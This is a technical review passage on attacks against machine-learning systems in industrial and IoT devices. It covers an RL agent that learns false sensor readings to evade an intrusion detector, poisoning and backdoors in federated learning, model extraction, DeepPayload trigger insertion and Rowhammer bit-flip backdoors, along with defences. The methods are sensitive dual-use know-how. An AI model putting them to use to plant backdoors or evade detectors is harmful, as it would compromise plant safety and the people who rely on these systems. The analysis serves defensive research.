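M.-S. Kim trained an attack program by reinforcement learning in a simulation. The simulation used data from SWaT and covered four sensors and six valves and pumps. The program sat between the controller and this equipment, where it could change both the commands and the sensor readings.

The attack was meant to make a raw-water tank overflow. The controller had ordered the tank's outlet pump to run, but the attacker switched it off, so the water rose. The program then had to learn which false readings would hide this. It received a penalty whenever the intrusion detector flagged a manipulation, and otherwise a reward that grew as the water approached its upper limit.

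After training, the program reported that the water level was rising by about 0.1 mm per time step, while the real level rose by about 0.5 mm. The false reading passed because one of the detector's rules allowed a change of up to 0.2 mm when the inlet valve was open and the pump was running. The program also reported a normal flow through the stopped pump. That flow would have reached the next tank, so the program reported a slow rise there too, although the real level was constant.

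The detector's success rate fell as training went on:

| Rounds of training | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 200 | 50.7% |
| 300 | 44.2% |
| 400 | 11.3% |
| 500 | 5% |
| 600 | 0% |

Alsaidlani and colleagues describe this as a fall to zero after about 600 episodes, where an episode is one attempted attack. The figure in the original paper is 600 rounds of 100 episodes each, or 60,000 attempts, which makes the attack look much less practical. The program also needed feedback after every time step on whether the detector had raised an alarm. In a real plant, its early attempts would have set off thousands of alarms, and somebody would presumably have investigated. An attacker could avoid this by training the program on a simulation, but only if the simulation closely reproduced both the plant and its detector.

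The detector also used fixed rules rather than machine learning, so the attack is better evidence that false data injection is powerful than that learned detectors are weak. M.-S. Kim plans to test learned detectors later. The simulated attack lasted only 100 time steps, during which the water rose by about 50 mm. At that rate, the water would take around 670 steps to cross the tank's normal range of 490 to 826 mm.

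Even so, the experiment shows a limit of checking sensors against one another. The false readings were consistent, so comparing them would not have revealed the attack. A separate level gauge that the attacker couldn't reach, or a look inside the tank, would have shown the water rising.

### Control of some of the devices

In M.-S. Kim's experiment, the attacker could falsify every reading that mattered. In an earlier experiment, *Adversarial machine learning based partial-model attack in IoT* (2020), the attacker controlled only eight of the 20 devices whose data the system combined into a single decision. Tampering with those eight produced the wrong decision 83% of the time.

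The attacker controlled eight of the 20 devices, or 40%, though the paper describes this as a small part of the system. In a simple majority vote, eight false votes need only three more to reach 11, so the attacker wins whenever three of the 12 honest devices are wrong. The system in the paper instead used machine learning to combine the data, which may also give some devices more weight than others.

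These were numerical results, obtained without breaking into eight physical devices. Breaking into eight identical cameras with the same default password might take little more effort than breaking into one, while breaking into eight instruments on separate networks would take much more.

### Detecting altered inputs as they arrive

A running system can check its inputs and flag those that look altered. This leaves the original model in place, whereas adversarial retraining changes its weights. Many of these checks use autoencoders. An autoencoder trained on normal traffic should reconstruct it accurately and make larger errors on anything unfamiliar. The reconstruction error for an input x and its reconstruction x̂ is ‖x − x̂‖, and a large error suggests that something is wrong with the input.

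RADIANT, a detection system from Texas A&M University, uses three autoencoders: one trained only on benign data, one trained only on attack data, and one trained to remove noise. A final classifier uses their reconstruction errors and compressed codes to classify the input as hostile or benign. An altered attack might pass the original detector as normal but still produce an unusual combination of errors across the three autoencoders. Texas A&M Engineering's *A RADIANT future for cybersecurity* (2025) describes the system as a layer that operators can add in front of an existing detector without retraining it.

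Alsaidlani and colleagues tested RADIANT on power-system data against grey-box attacks. They report an F1 score of 91.4% against HopSkipJump, with false alarms on 1.2% of benign inputs. Against ZOO, the F1 score was 85.9% and the false alarm rate was 1.4%.

Those false alarm rates are low for an experiment but could still be a burden in a plant. If the gateway from the earlier pump example checked one benign input every second, a rate of 1.2% would produce more than 1,000 false alarms a day. Operators might start to ignore the alarms, or set the system to respond only after several in a row, which would give a real attack more time.

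More seriously, the tests did not include an attacker who knows how RADIANT works. Such an attacker could look for an input that both fools the original detector and keeps the reconstruction errors normal. The second requirement makes the search harder, but *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on detectors that rely on reconstruction error. As M.-S. Kim describes the method, Erba and colleagues used their own autoencoder to learn the limits of each sensor's readings, then altered the readings in real time. This greatly reduced the detectors' accuracy.

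Other teams have tried variations on the same defence. Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli built ROLDEF, a layered system that uses a denoising autoencoder and first checks for adversarial inputs. *On and off the manifold* pairs its attack with an autoencoder defence that requires no knowledge of how the attacker created the input. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) considers the case where an attacker has evaded an intrusion detector that is itself an autoencoder.

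Another approach is to examine how a model reached its answer. Perales Gómez and colleagues returned to the problem in 2025 with a detector that uses SHAP, a technique for estimating how much each input feature contributed to an output. An altered reading may produce the same output as a normal one, but with unusual contributions from the input features. Alsaidlani and colleagues give the method's F1 score as 0.94 on a simulated chemical process and 0.99 on SWaT. Both tests used a modified form of the BIM attack, so the scores don't show how well the method would handle other attacks.

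One online detector in the review scored 98.09% on a standard set of IoT traffic but only 43.6% on data-theft traffic generated by a GAN. The review calls this figure accuracy in one place and F1 in another, but the drop is large either way.

RADIANT's developers plan to test it against attackers who know its design and against a wider range of decision-based attacks. Texas A&M Engineering also describes planned field studies with plant operators to measure detection time and how efficiently staff sort real alarms from false ones.

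## Experiments with poisoned training data

In published poisoning experiments, the damage ranges from a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy to a model that does no better than guessing. The results vary mainly because experimenters let the attacker control different amounts of the training data, or different numbers of the devices that take part in training.

### False labels, invented readings and triggers

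Suppose the pump's model uses a single number, the strength of the vibration in millimetres per second. Its training data consist of ten recordings from healthy bearings, all at 2, and ten from worn bearings, all at 8. Training averages each group and puts the alarm threshold halfway between the two averages, at 5.

In label flipping, the attacker changes the recordings' labels but not the recordings themselves. If the attacker labels four of the recordings of worn bearings "healthy", the healthy average rises to about 3.7 and the threshold to about 5.9, so a worn bearing that vibrates at 5.5 no longer sets off the alarm. Every recording is genuine, so a check for impossible readings won't find the attack.

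In outlier injection, the attacker adds extreme values instead. One invented recording at 46, labelled "healthy", raises the healthy average to 6 and the threshold to 7, a larger shift than the four false labels caused. But the recording is much easier to spot, because no healthy bearing vibrates at that level.

For a backdoor, suppose the trigger is a short tone. Let v be the vibration, and let p be 1 if the recording contains the tone and 0 if it doesn't. The model raises an alarm when this score is above zero:

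s = v − 5 − wp

The clean recordings contain no tone, so p is always 0 and the weight w has no effect on them. The attacker adds recordings of worn bearings, at 8, that contain the tone and are labeled "healthy". To fit these, training has to raise w to at least 3. The model still scores every clean recording as before, so its test accuracy doesn't change, but anyone who plays the tone near a worn bearing can silence the alarm.

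The trigger can also be a natural feature of the scene. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of cars with stripes in the background. An attacker who uses such a trigger doesn't need to alter the input later and can simply wait for a scene that contains it.

### One bad update among ten

In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current model to a group of devices, called clients, and each client returns an update, the difference between its new weights and the ones it received.

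An attacker can feed false data to a client and let it train normally. An attacker who has taken over the client's software can also write the update directly, including values that no real data would produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues designed an attack in which the client trains the model to increase the loss, then scales the update to get past the server's checks.

Suppose ten clients each send an update for a single weight. Nine honest clients send 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and so on up to 1.4, which average 1. The tenth sends −20. The mean of all ten is (9 − 20) ÷ 10 = −1.1, so the weight moves down even though nine of the ten updates were positive. The median, the middle of the sorted values, is 0.95. If the tenth client sent −20,000 instead, the mean would fall to about −2,000 but the median would not change.

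Robust aggregation methods limit the influence of bad updates. The table shows three of them applied to the same ten values. The last column gives the accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues measured on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 1,000 clients and no attack.

| Rule | What the server does | Result for the ten values | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds the values and divides by ten | −1.1 | 86.6% |
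| Median | Takes the middle of the sorted values | 0.95 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest, then averages the rest | 0.95 | 86.6% |
| Norm bounding | Shrinks any update above a limit (here 2), then averages | 0.7 | 86.6% |

In that test, the median lost 2.4 points without any attacker. One likely reason is that it also ignores honest clients whose data are unusual, such as a pump that runs in extreme cold.

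### What an attacker can still do against a median

The malicious tenth client lowered the median slightly, from 1 for the nine honest clients to 0.95. If five malicious clients joined the nine honest ones and all sent low values, the median would fall to 0.75. While honest clients are in the majority, the median can't leave the range of their values, but the attacker can still move it within that range. A malicious value of 0.5 lowers the median as much as −20 does and looks far more ordinary.

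This matters most late in training, when honest updates scatter around zero because the model is nearly finished. If the nine honest values run from −0.4 to 0.4, one malicious client moves the median from 0 to −0.05, and five move it to −0.25, so the attacker decides the direction of the update. Honest clients start the next round from the altered model and will push it back, so the damage depends on whether the attacker's changes add up faster than the honest clients can correct them.

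In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) measured two older attacks and found that the malicious updates often reversed direction from one round to the next. In the later part of training, each attack reversed the direction of its changes to more than a third of the model's weights every round, which cancelled much of their effect.

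The PoisonedFL attack picks a random direction, up or down, for each weight and keeps to it throughout training. It needs no data from honest clients and no knowledge of the server's defence. The attacker counts how many weights moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. If the count is no higher than chance would produce, the server has probably filtered out the malicious updates, so the attacker makes the next ones smaller.

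Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones. With the median as the defence, the attack raised the model's error rate on handwritten digits from 4.72% to 86.49%, where random guessing would give 90%. None of the seven earlier attacks they tried raised the error rate above 9%. PoisonedFL was less effective against some other combinations of dataset and defence. On a dataset of customer purchases, a defence called FLAME held the error rate to 28%, compared with 12% without an attack.

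A server could look for clients whose updates always push the model in the same direction. Xie and colleagues built such a detector and then evaded it by flipping a small, random part of the direction in each round.

### Four detectors, three datasets

Poisoning doesn't require federated learning, and most owners of intrusion detectors train them on one central dataset. In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) trained four types of model this way: logistic regression, a random forest, a deep neural network and gradient boosting. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, much like the three-feature detector described earlier. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the last.

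The team first trained each model on clean data from three public collections of IoT traffic: CICIoT2023, Edge-IIoTset and N-BaIoT. On Edge-IIoTset, the neural network and both tree-based models reached about 99% accuracy. The other two datasets separated the models more clearly:

| Model | CICIoT2023 accuracy | CICIoT2023 F1 | N-BaIoT accuracy | N-BaIoT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.29% | 74.24% | 91.54% | 88.20% |
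| Gradient boosting | 99.06% | 71.06% | 99.96% | 99.91% |
| Logistic regression | 83.88% | 53.89% | 90.30% | 85.35% |

Before any poisoning, the best model on CICIoT2023 had an accuracy of 99% but an F1 score of 74%, which suggests that it was missing many of the rarer attacks.

The team then retrained the models on data poisoned in four ways. Besides label flipping and outlier injection, they used feature impersonation, which makes hostile traffic resemble normal traffic, and synthetic outliers, which are artificial records with abnormal statistics.

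| Poisoning method | Random forest and gradient boosting | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Notable but smaller losses | Among the largest losses, which reached 40% | Among the largest losses, which reached 40% |
| Outlier injection | Held up on Edge-IIoTset and N-BaIoT | Marked drops on CICIoT2023 | Lower precision and recall on CICIoT2023 |
| Feature impersonation | More resilient | Sharp drops on CICIoT2023 | Sharp drops on CICIoT2023 |
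| Synthetic outliers | Largely stable | Moderate drop on CICIoT2023, slight on N-BaIoT | Largely stable |

The poisoned data may have affected the tree-based models less because a tree can isolate a few wrong records in one small branch, while in logistic regression every wrong record influences the same decision boundary.

The 40% loss is hard to interpret because Wulnye and colleagues don't state what share of the training data they poisoned. A loss that large would be far more alarming from flipping one label in 50 than from flipping half of them. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the test labels stayed clean. If the team flipped some of those too, even a perfect detector would lose accuracy, because its correct answers on those examples would count as errors. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the size of the losses.

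Label flipping did the most damage in the experiment by Wulnye and colleagues, but they rate it the easiest of the four methods to detect, provided that someone checks the labels.

Alsaidlani and colleagues reviewed industrial experiments on poisoning. In one, an attacker cut a model's accuracy from 99.8% to 63.5% by adding GAN-generated samples to a central training set. In another, poisoning succeeded in 20% to 60% of attempts against three types of detector. Alsaidlani and colleagues consider poisoning credible where training is federated or continuous, but want a stronger justification for assuming that an attacker can reach a central dataset used offline.

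### A detector that keeps training

Some detectors update with every new record to follow changes in the network. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested five such models, all based on decision trees. They replayed a recorded dataset, IoTID20, as a stream and poisoned none, 40% or all of the training records.

They also tried a defence that they call adversarial training, which adds an extra attacked example to each training batch. Under label flipping, the accuracy figures were:

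| Model | No poison | 40% | 100% | No poison, with defence | 40%, with defence | 100%, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 70.3% |
| Adaptive random forest | 94.2% | 83.9% | 5.8% | 12.3% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Leveraging bagging | 89.8% | 19.1% | 5.8% | 42.9% | 29.6% | 54.3% |
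| Streaming random patches | 93.6% | 28.6% | 5.5% | 11.2% | 15.3% | 90.6% |

The two Hoeffding trees probably learned very little even without poisoning, which would explain why 40% poisoning does not appear to affect them. If 94.2% of the records belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class has an accuracy of 94.2%, a precision averaged over both classes of 0.942², or about 0.89, and an F1 score of 0.914. Three of the five models have exactly these scores without any attack. Flipping 40% of the labels still leaves the larger class with about 59% of them, so a model that always predicts the majority class keeps giving the same answer. Flipping all of them makes the other class the majority, and accuracy drops to 5.8%.

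The two models that did more than this, Leveraging Bagging and Streaming Random Patches, lost 71 and 65 points at a poisoning rate of 40%. Their results are more informative, though an attacker who can flip that many labels has a lot of control.

The defence did serious harm when there was no attack, and worked best when every label was false. This is probably because the extra examples came from the same label-flipping procedure. With two classes, flipping a label reverses whether it is correct, so the defence would add false labels to clean data and true labels to fully poisoned data. This differs from usual adversarial training, where the attacked inputs keep their correct labels. Nwokoye and colleagues conclude that their findings support adversarial training, but accept that it did not consistently reduce the effect of label flipping.

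In a second attack, Nwokoye and colleagues shifted each feature at random by up to 10% of its range and left the labels unchanged. The effects were small or erratic. Leveraging bagging fell from 89.4% to 60.7% with 40% of the records altered, then rose to 94.2% with all of them altered. They left repeated runs and significance tests to future work, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

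They also used drift detectors, which raise an alarm when the pattern of a model's errors changes. The detectors were poor at identifying poisoning. The most sensitive one raised 13 alarms for the Hoeffding tree on clean data and 13 with 40% of the labels flipped. None of its alarms in the label-flipping tests coincided with a poisoned record.

### From false readings to training data

In both experiments, the researchers edited the training data themselves. If a system retrains on its own logs, an attacker may be able to poison the training data by forging sensor readings. Alsaidlani and colleagues identify this as a gap in the research and describe no experiment that covers the whole attack, from the forged readings to the retrained model.

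Suppose the pump's anomaly detector accepts any vibration up to 10% above the previous month's average and retrains every month on the readings it accepted. The average starts at 2, so the limit is 2.2. An attacker who controls the sensor reports readings that average 2.18. They cause no alarm, the archive stores them as normal, and the next version of the detector has a limit of about 2.4. If the attacker raises the readings by 9% each month, the average after a year is about 5.6. A reading that high would have set off the alarm at the start, but the detector now accepts it, so a bearing could wear out at that level without a warning.

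The system itself labeled everything that raised no alarm as normal, and the attacker did not alter any labels. A system that takes its labels from maintenance records would be harder to mislead, because a mechanic who opened the pump would find a sound bearing and might suspect the sensor.

The random noise in the experiment by Nwokoye and colleagues only weakly imitates this attack, because random changes partly cancel out in training, while the pump's attacker always pushes in the same direction, as in PoisonedFL. One precaution is to test each new version of the detector against readings from before the first retraining. It would then fail on old recordings of worn bearings, even though it agreed with last month's data.

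### How many devices can an attacker control?

PoisonedFL needed one fake client for every five genuine ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues had already objected in 2021 to assuming that attackers control such a large share of clients. They found that earlier work on lowering a federated model's overall accuracy typically assumed the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the clients, in systems of only 50 to 100 clients. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them.

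Four researchers put the practical limit on compromised clients at about 0.1% for an attacker who can only plant false data, and 0.01% for one who writes updates directly. For Gboard, even 0.01% is 100,000 phones. The researchers based these limits on surveys and discussions with specialists, not on measured attacks. Two of them worked at Google, so they knew such systems but also had some stake in the answer.

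Within those limits, robust aggregation kept the loss of accuracy to about one point or less on all three datasets. Plain averaging also lost less accuracy than expected, though the paper is inconsistent about how much. For FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the introduction reports losses of 2 points from false data and 10 from malicious updates, while the results section reports about 5 and 2.

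Their explanation is that the server picks only a few clients in each round. If it picks 50 and 0.01% of all clients are malicious, the chance of including at least one malicious client is about 0.5%. If 20% are malicious, almost every round includes one. The protection weakens as the server picks more clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention production systems that pick up to 5,000 per round, which would raise the chance to about 39% even with only 0.01% malicious. With plain averaging, a single malicious update can ruin the model.

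Their measure of damage also favours the defender. They compared the highest accuracy the model reached during training, with and without the attack, so a model that reached 82% and then collapsed would still score 82%. This measure suits an owner who keeps every version and releases the best one, but not one who automatically releases the latest.

The cost estimate may not apply to connected devices, because it is based on an attacker having to break into well-defended Android phones, and many cameras and gateways are easier targets. N-BaIoT, one of the datasets in the April 2026 study, contains traffic from devices infected by Mirai and Bashlite, two networks of hijacked IoT devices.

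The number of clients matters even more. For federations of up to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues found false data ineffective even against plain averaging. They did not test malicious updates in these federations because they thought an attacker was unlikely to break into a professionally run organisation and stay inside. A pump manufacturer with 50 customers might run a federation of that size without that level of security. One hijacked gateway would be 2% of the clients, 200 times the suggested limit, and the server would use its update in every round.

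### Fake clients and a test under practical conditions

Xie and colleagues argue that an attacker may not need to hijack any devices, because software on one laptop can imitate many phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues had set this possibility aside by assuming that production systems already keep out fake accounts. Much of the disagreement is about whether those systems do so.

*Fake or Compromised?* (2024) assigns a cost to both fake and compromised clients, with each fake client costing $1. Adding 179 fake clients to a system with 3,400 honest ones, a 5% share, cut accuracy by 1.44 points, even with norm bounding. Adding 1,458 cut it by 17.04 points. Reaching a 5% share in a system the size of Gboard would take more than 50 million fake clients. A manufacturer with a few thousand devices is therefore more vulnerable to this attack than Google, unless its server accepts updates only from devices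 that can prove their identity.

Coordinating malicious clients also takes the attacker effort. *XFED* (2026) introduces an attack on robust aggregation in which the malicious clients don't collude.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) compares the usual laboratory conditions with more practical ones, in which attackers miss some rounds, control few clients and face differences between devices and connections. The attacks were weaker and less stable under the practical conditions, which supports the 2021 argument by Shejwalkar and colleagues. Several backdoor attacks still had a high success rate on photographs, film reviews and news articles. This doesn't conflict with the 2021 results, because those experiments left out backdoors. The 2026 paper omits its results on attacks that lower overall accuracy because they were incomplete, so it doesn't directly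 test the 2021 claim.

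## Experiments on models stored in devices

In the poisoning experiments, the attacker had to influence training. Someone who buys a camera or gateway can instead attack the finished model by copying the device's storage, running programs on it or measuring how much power it draws. Researchers have copied thousands of models from phone apps, and in other experiments they ruined a model by changing a single bit in memory. Most of this work used phones, PCs or workstations, so not all of the results apply to smaller devices.

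### Copying the model

The simplest way to extract a model is to read its file. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* summarises a 2024 study that examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted about 16,500 models. Searching the app packages succeeded for 48.81% of all the models and 33.83% of the distinct ones. More elaborate methods, such as reading the model from working memory, often failed on real apps even though they had worked in a testbed.

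Encrypting the model file offers limited protection, because the app has to decrypt the model before using it. A tool called DeMistify finds the parts of an app that load and run the model, then runs them under the attacker's control. It reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps.

Anyone can download an app, but the owner of a gateway may have to read the model out of a memory chip. The review gives no comparable count for cameras, meters or factory equipment. It cites a survey of microcontrollers by Huckelberry and colleagues, who found that obfuscation (disguising the model's structure and weights) takes too much computing power for such small chips. Hardware settings that block outsiders from reading the chip's memory are still practical.

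An attacker who can't read the model file can still query the model. If the three-feature intrusion detector from the evasion example returned its score, an attacker could work out its bias and weights with four queries. An input of (0, 0, 0) scores −0.6, which is the bias. Inputs of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) score 0.2, −1.1 and −0.3, and subtracting the bias from each gives the weights 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3. A neural network has far too many weights for this, so the attacker collects many inputs and outputs and trains a substitute model on them. In one study in the review, evasion attacks developed on such substitutes succeeded 66.6% of the time across ten real apps.

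A cloud service can limit queries or look for suspicious ones. The owner of a device can disconnect it and query it all night.

Timing measurements can reveal a model's structure, which makes a substitute easier to build. One team timed each operation on a phone's graphics processor and identified the structure with 97.2% accuracy, even after the developers had disguised the operations' names. Another team used timing information from shared cache memory and made extraction up to 5.8 times as effective as without it.

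### What a stolen copy is worth

Copying a model file does not immediately give the attacker white-box access. Developers usually compile a model before putting it on a phone, and the compiled version can calculate outputs but not the gradients that FGSM and PGD need. REOM, a reverse-engineering tool, converts models compiled for TensorFlow Lite into PyTorch models, which can calculate gradients. It succeeded with 92.6% of 244 models taken from real apps.

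PGD attacks that used the gradients succeeded against these models 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for a black-box attack. The gap probably overstates how much extracting a model helps an attacker in general, because the substitute-model study above reached a 66.6% success rate without the original weights. Another team extracted the apps' models and worked out which public model each developer had started from. Its attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time.

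For the pump, an attacker could copy the model from one used gateway and spend months developing a vibration signal that every gateway with the same model classifies as healthy.

### What researchers attack and protect

The review sorts its 17 attack papers by technique, and its defence papers by the threat they address:

| Category | Attack papers | Defence papers | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
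| Evasion | 6 | 0 | Altering inputs to an app's model |
| Model theft | 4 | 27 | Rebuilding a compiled model |
| Data privacy | 2 | 10 | Reconstructing images from a model's intermediate results |
| Physical | 2 | 3 | Inferring a model's structure from timing |
| Integrity | 2 | 3 | Adding a backdoor to a finished model |
| Availability | 1 | 0 | Making the model use more battery power |

The defence column adds up to 43, although the review includes 44 defence papers. According to the abstract, half of these papers deal with model theft, and according to the conclusion, about two thirds do, but the count is 27 of 44, or 61%.

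The count of zero for evasion may be too low, because the search for defences used terms such as "trusted execution", "obfuscation" and "privacy-preserving", but none specific to evasion. It could easily have missed a paper on making phone models robust to altered images.

Many of the defences rely on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that other software on the device can't read. Its memory is usually too small for a whole model, so 15 of the 44 papers split the model. T-Slices, for example, cuts each layer into pieces, then decrypts and runs them one at a time inside the protected area.

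Someone holding the device may still be able to read the main memory chips directly, because some of these environments leave their data there unencrypted. GuardiaNN keeps the data encrypted in main memory and decrypts it only in memory on the processor chip.

### Adding a backdoor to a finished model

An attacker who can replace the model file can plant a backdoor without any training data. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) showed how to do this with a compiled model. They reverse-engineered the file to recover its sequence of operations, then added a trigger detector, a small neural network that checks the input for a chosen object or pattern. They also added a few operations that return the attacker's output when the trigger is detected and the original output otherwise.

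In simplified form, let f(x) be the original output and t the output the attacker wants. The detector gives d(x) = 1 if it finds the trigger and 0 otherwise. The altered model then calculates

y = (1 − d(x))·f(x) + d(x)·t

Without the trigger, y equals f(x), and all the original weights remain. Accuracy on ordinary data falls only if the detector finds a trigger that isn't there.

The detector recognised the trigger up to 93.5% of the time, and the attack worked on 54 of 116 Android apps (47%). These were the researchers' own tests on existing apps, not attacks found in use. In a later study, *MalModel*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid malicious software inside models and succeeded with 41% of the apps that had a model on the device. The 47% and 41% describe different attacks on different samples, so they don't show that apps became safer.

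An attacker can also alter the code that prepares a model's input without changing the model. In a 2023 experiment described in the review, malicious code changed an image's settings before it reached the model. The attack worked on 81.56% of 320 apps and required no knowledge of the model.

### Why one bit can matter

Small devices often store weights as 8-bit signed integers. The eight bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the number 5 is 00000101. Flipping the last bit gives 4, a small change. Flipping the first bit instead gives 10000101, or −128 + 5 = −123. If this weight multiplies an input of 10, its contribution to the output changes from 50 to −1,230.

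Larger models often use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits:

value = (−1)<sup>sign</sup> × 2<sup>exponent − 127</sup> × (1 + mantissa)

The weight 0.75 has an exponent of 126 and a mantissa of 0.5. Flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles the weight to 1.5, while flipping the highest changes it to about 2.55 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which dominates everything else the model calculates.

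An attacker can sometimes flip bits without permission to write to them. DRAM, the usual working memory of computers and phones, stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading one row many times in quick succession can disturb the charge in nearby rows, an effect called Rowhammer.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated Rowhammer on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card with 48 GB of memory. They found eight bits that they could flip and tested four of them on image classifiers with 16-bit weights. The results for two of these bits were:

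| Model | Accuracy before | After flipping the highest exponent bit of one weight | After flipping a mantissa bit of one weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

The models choose among 1,000 classes, so an accuracy of 0.1% is no better than guessing. Each figure is the worst result from 50 attempts, and the team moved the model in memory between attempts so that the flip hit a different weight each time. When the flip was in the exponent bit, though, eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of the accuracy on average.

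### A backdoor from a single flip

A model that guesses at random will soon attract attention. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) instead used one bit flip to plant a backdoor, in an attack called OneFlip. It succeeded on 99.6% of inputs that contained the trigger, on average, and reduced accuracy on clean inputs by only 0.06 points.

OneFlip flips one bit of a weight in the model's last layer. Suppose the weight is 0.75 and its input from an ordinary image is 0.1, so it adds 0.075 to the score for one class. After the flip, the weight is 1.5 and adds 0.15, which rarely changes the model's answer. The attacker then designs a faint pattern that raises the input to 10. When an image contains this pattern, the weight adds 15 to the score, enough for the model to choose that class.

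The attack needs both the pattern and the flip. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the pattern alone produced the attacker's answer 14% of the time and the flip alone 10%, compared with 99.96% for the two together. On a set of German traffic signs, the full attack succeeded 99.35% of the time and lowered ordinary accuracy from 90.85% to 90.69%.

Li, Meng and colleagues ran the models on two Intel desktop PCs, one with Samsung DDR3 memory and the other with Hynix DDR4. They found 22,918 memory cells across the two machines that they could flip. The same cells remained vulnerable after a restart, so an attacker could repeat the flip even if the owner reloaded a clean copy of the model.

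*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) had already reported the first backdoor planted by Rowhammer on actual hardware rather than in simulation.

*ROBBIN* (2026) objects that such attacks, including OneFlip, still make the attacker's task look too easy. Only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, and their positions differ between devices. Hammering may also flip nearby bits, and one unintended flip in an exponent could wreck the model that the attacker wanted to keep working. Position is less of an obstacle for OneFlip, because its CIFAR-10 model had 789 suitable weights and the attacker needs only one that can line up with a vulnerable cell, but having more weights to choose from doesn't prevent unintended flips.

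### Do these conditions hold on small devices?

GPUHammer works only if the attacker can run code on the same graphics card as the victim and error correction is switched off. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on two of the NVIDIA cards they tested, the RTX 3080 and the A100. The attack therefore threatens a pump manufacturer's cloud service more than its gateways.

Error correction would repair a single flipped bit on the A6000, but it would use 6.5% of the memory and cause a slowdown of 3% to 10%. However, *GPUThor* (2026) reports up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks on graphics cards and concludes that error correction is not a secure defence.

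OneFlip also requires the attacker to run a program on the same machine as the model and to know all the model's weights. A phone or a large gateway could meet both conditions. Such devices run several programs at once and use DRAM, and Lin and colleagues cite earlier Rowhammer attacks on phones. A microcontroller in a sensor typically runs a single program and keeps its weights in other kinds of memory, so the attack is unlikely to work there.

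OneFlip targets 32-bit weights, which small devices often avoid to save space. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* introduces a one-bit attack designed for integer weights, so using them is not a sufficient defence.

An attacker who physically holds a device has easier options. If the model file is writable, the attacker can replace it. If it isn't, the attacker can cause memory errors by changing the chip's voltage or temperature, or by applying electromagnetic pulses.

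### Checking that a model is unchanged

Before loading a model, a device can compare the file's checksum, or hash, with an approved value. An attacker who can rewrite the model may also be able to rewrite that value, so the manufacturer signs the approved value with a private key that never leaves the company. The device needs only the matching public key to check the signature, and can check software updates the same way.

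This would catch a model altered by DeepPayload's method, but not one altered by OneFlip, which changes the copy in working memory after the check and leaves the file intact. IoTCloak, one of the defences in the review, covers some of this gap on small processors. The hardware intercepts writes to the memory that holds the model and its code, and the device recalculates hashes for areas that the hardware can't monitor. But Rowhammer flips a bit without a write command, so only the repeated hashing could detect it.

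Defences also need to check the code that runs the model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked this code in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, and defences that examined only the model missed the change.

Customers who license a model may have no access to its weights and no approved hash to compare. The supplier could give them test inputs close to the model's decision boundary, where small changes to the weights are likely to change the answer. Suppliers may refuse because those inputs also reveal where the boundary is.

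### Checking power consumption

In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak (2025) tried to detect tampering from outside the model by measuring the processor's power consumption. This varies slightly with the numbers the processor is handling, so altered weights should produce a different pattern. They tested the method on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller running four small models.

While the model is known to be sound, the owner gives it the same input 500 times and records the power used each time. One filtered recording, or trace, becomes the template. The owner calculates how closely each of the other 499 matches it, which gives the normal range of variation. To check the model later, the owner repeats the input a few times and compares the new traces with the template. The Mann-Whitney U test then ranks the new match values among the 499 old ones and estimates the probability of such ranks if nothing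 had changed. Michscan raises an alarm when that probability is below 10<sup>−5</sup>.

With five traces per check, Michscan detected all 1,200 altered models and raised no false alarms in 400 checks of unaltered ones. Ten traces gave the same result. With three traces, performance collapsed. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 100:

| Task | Backdoor | Poisoning | Bit flips | Unaltered model |
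|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken keywords | 78 | 43 | 16 | 23 |
| Detecting a person in an image | 61 | 52 | 27 | 52 |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 images | 84 | 77 | 15 | 46 |
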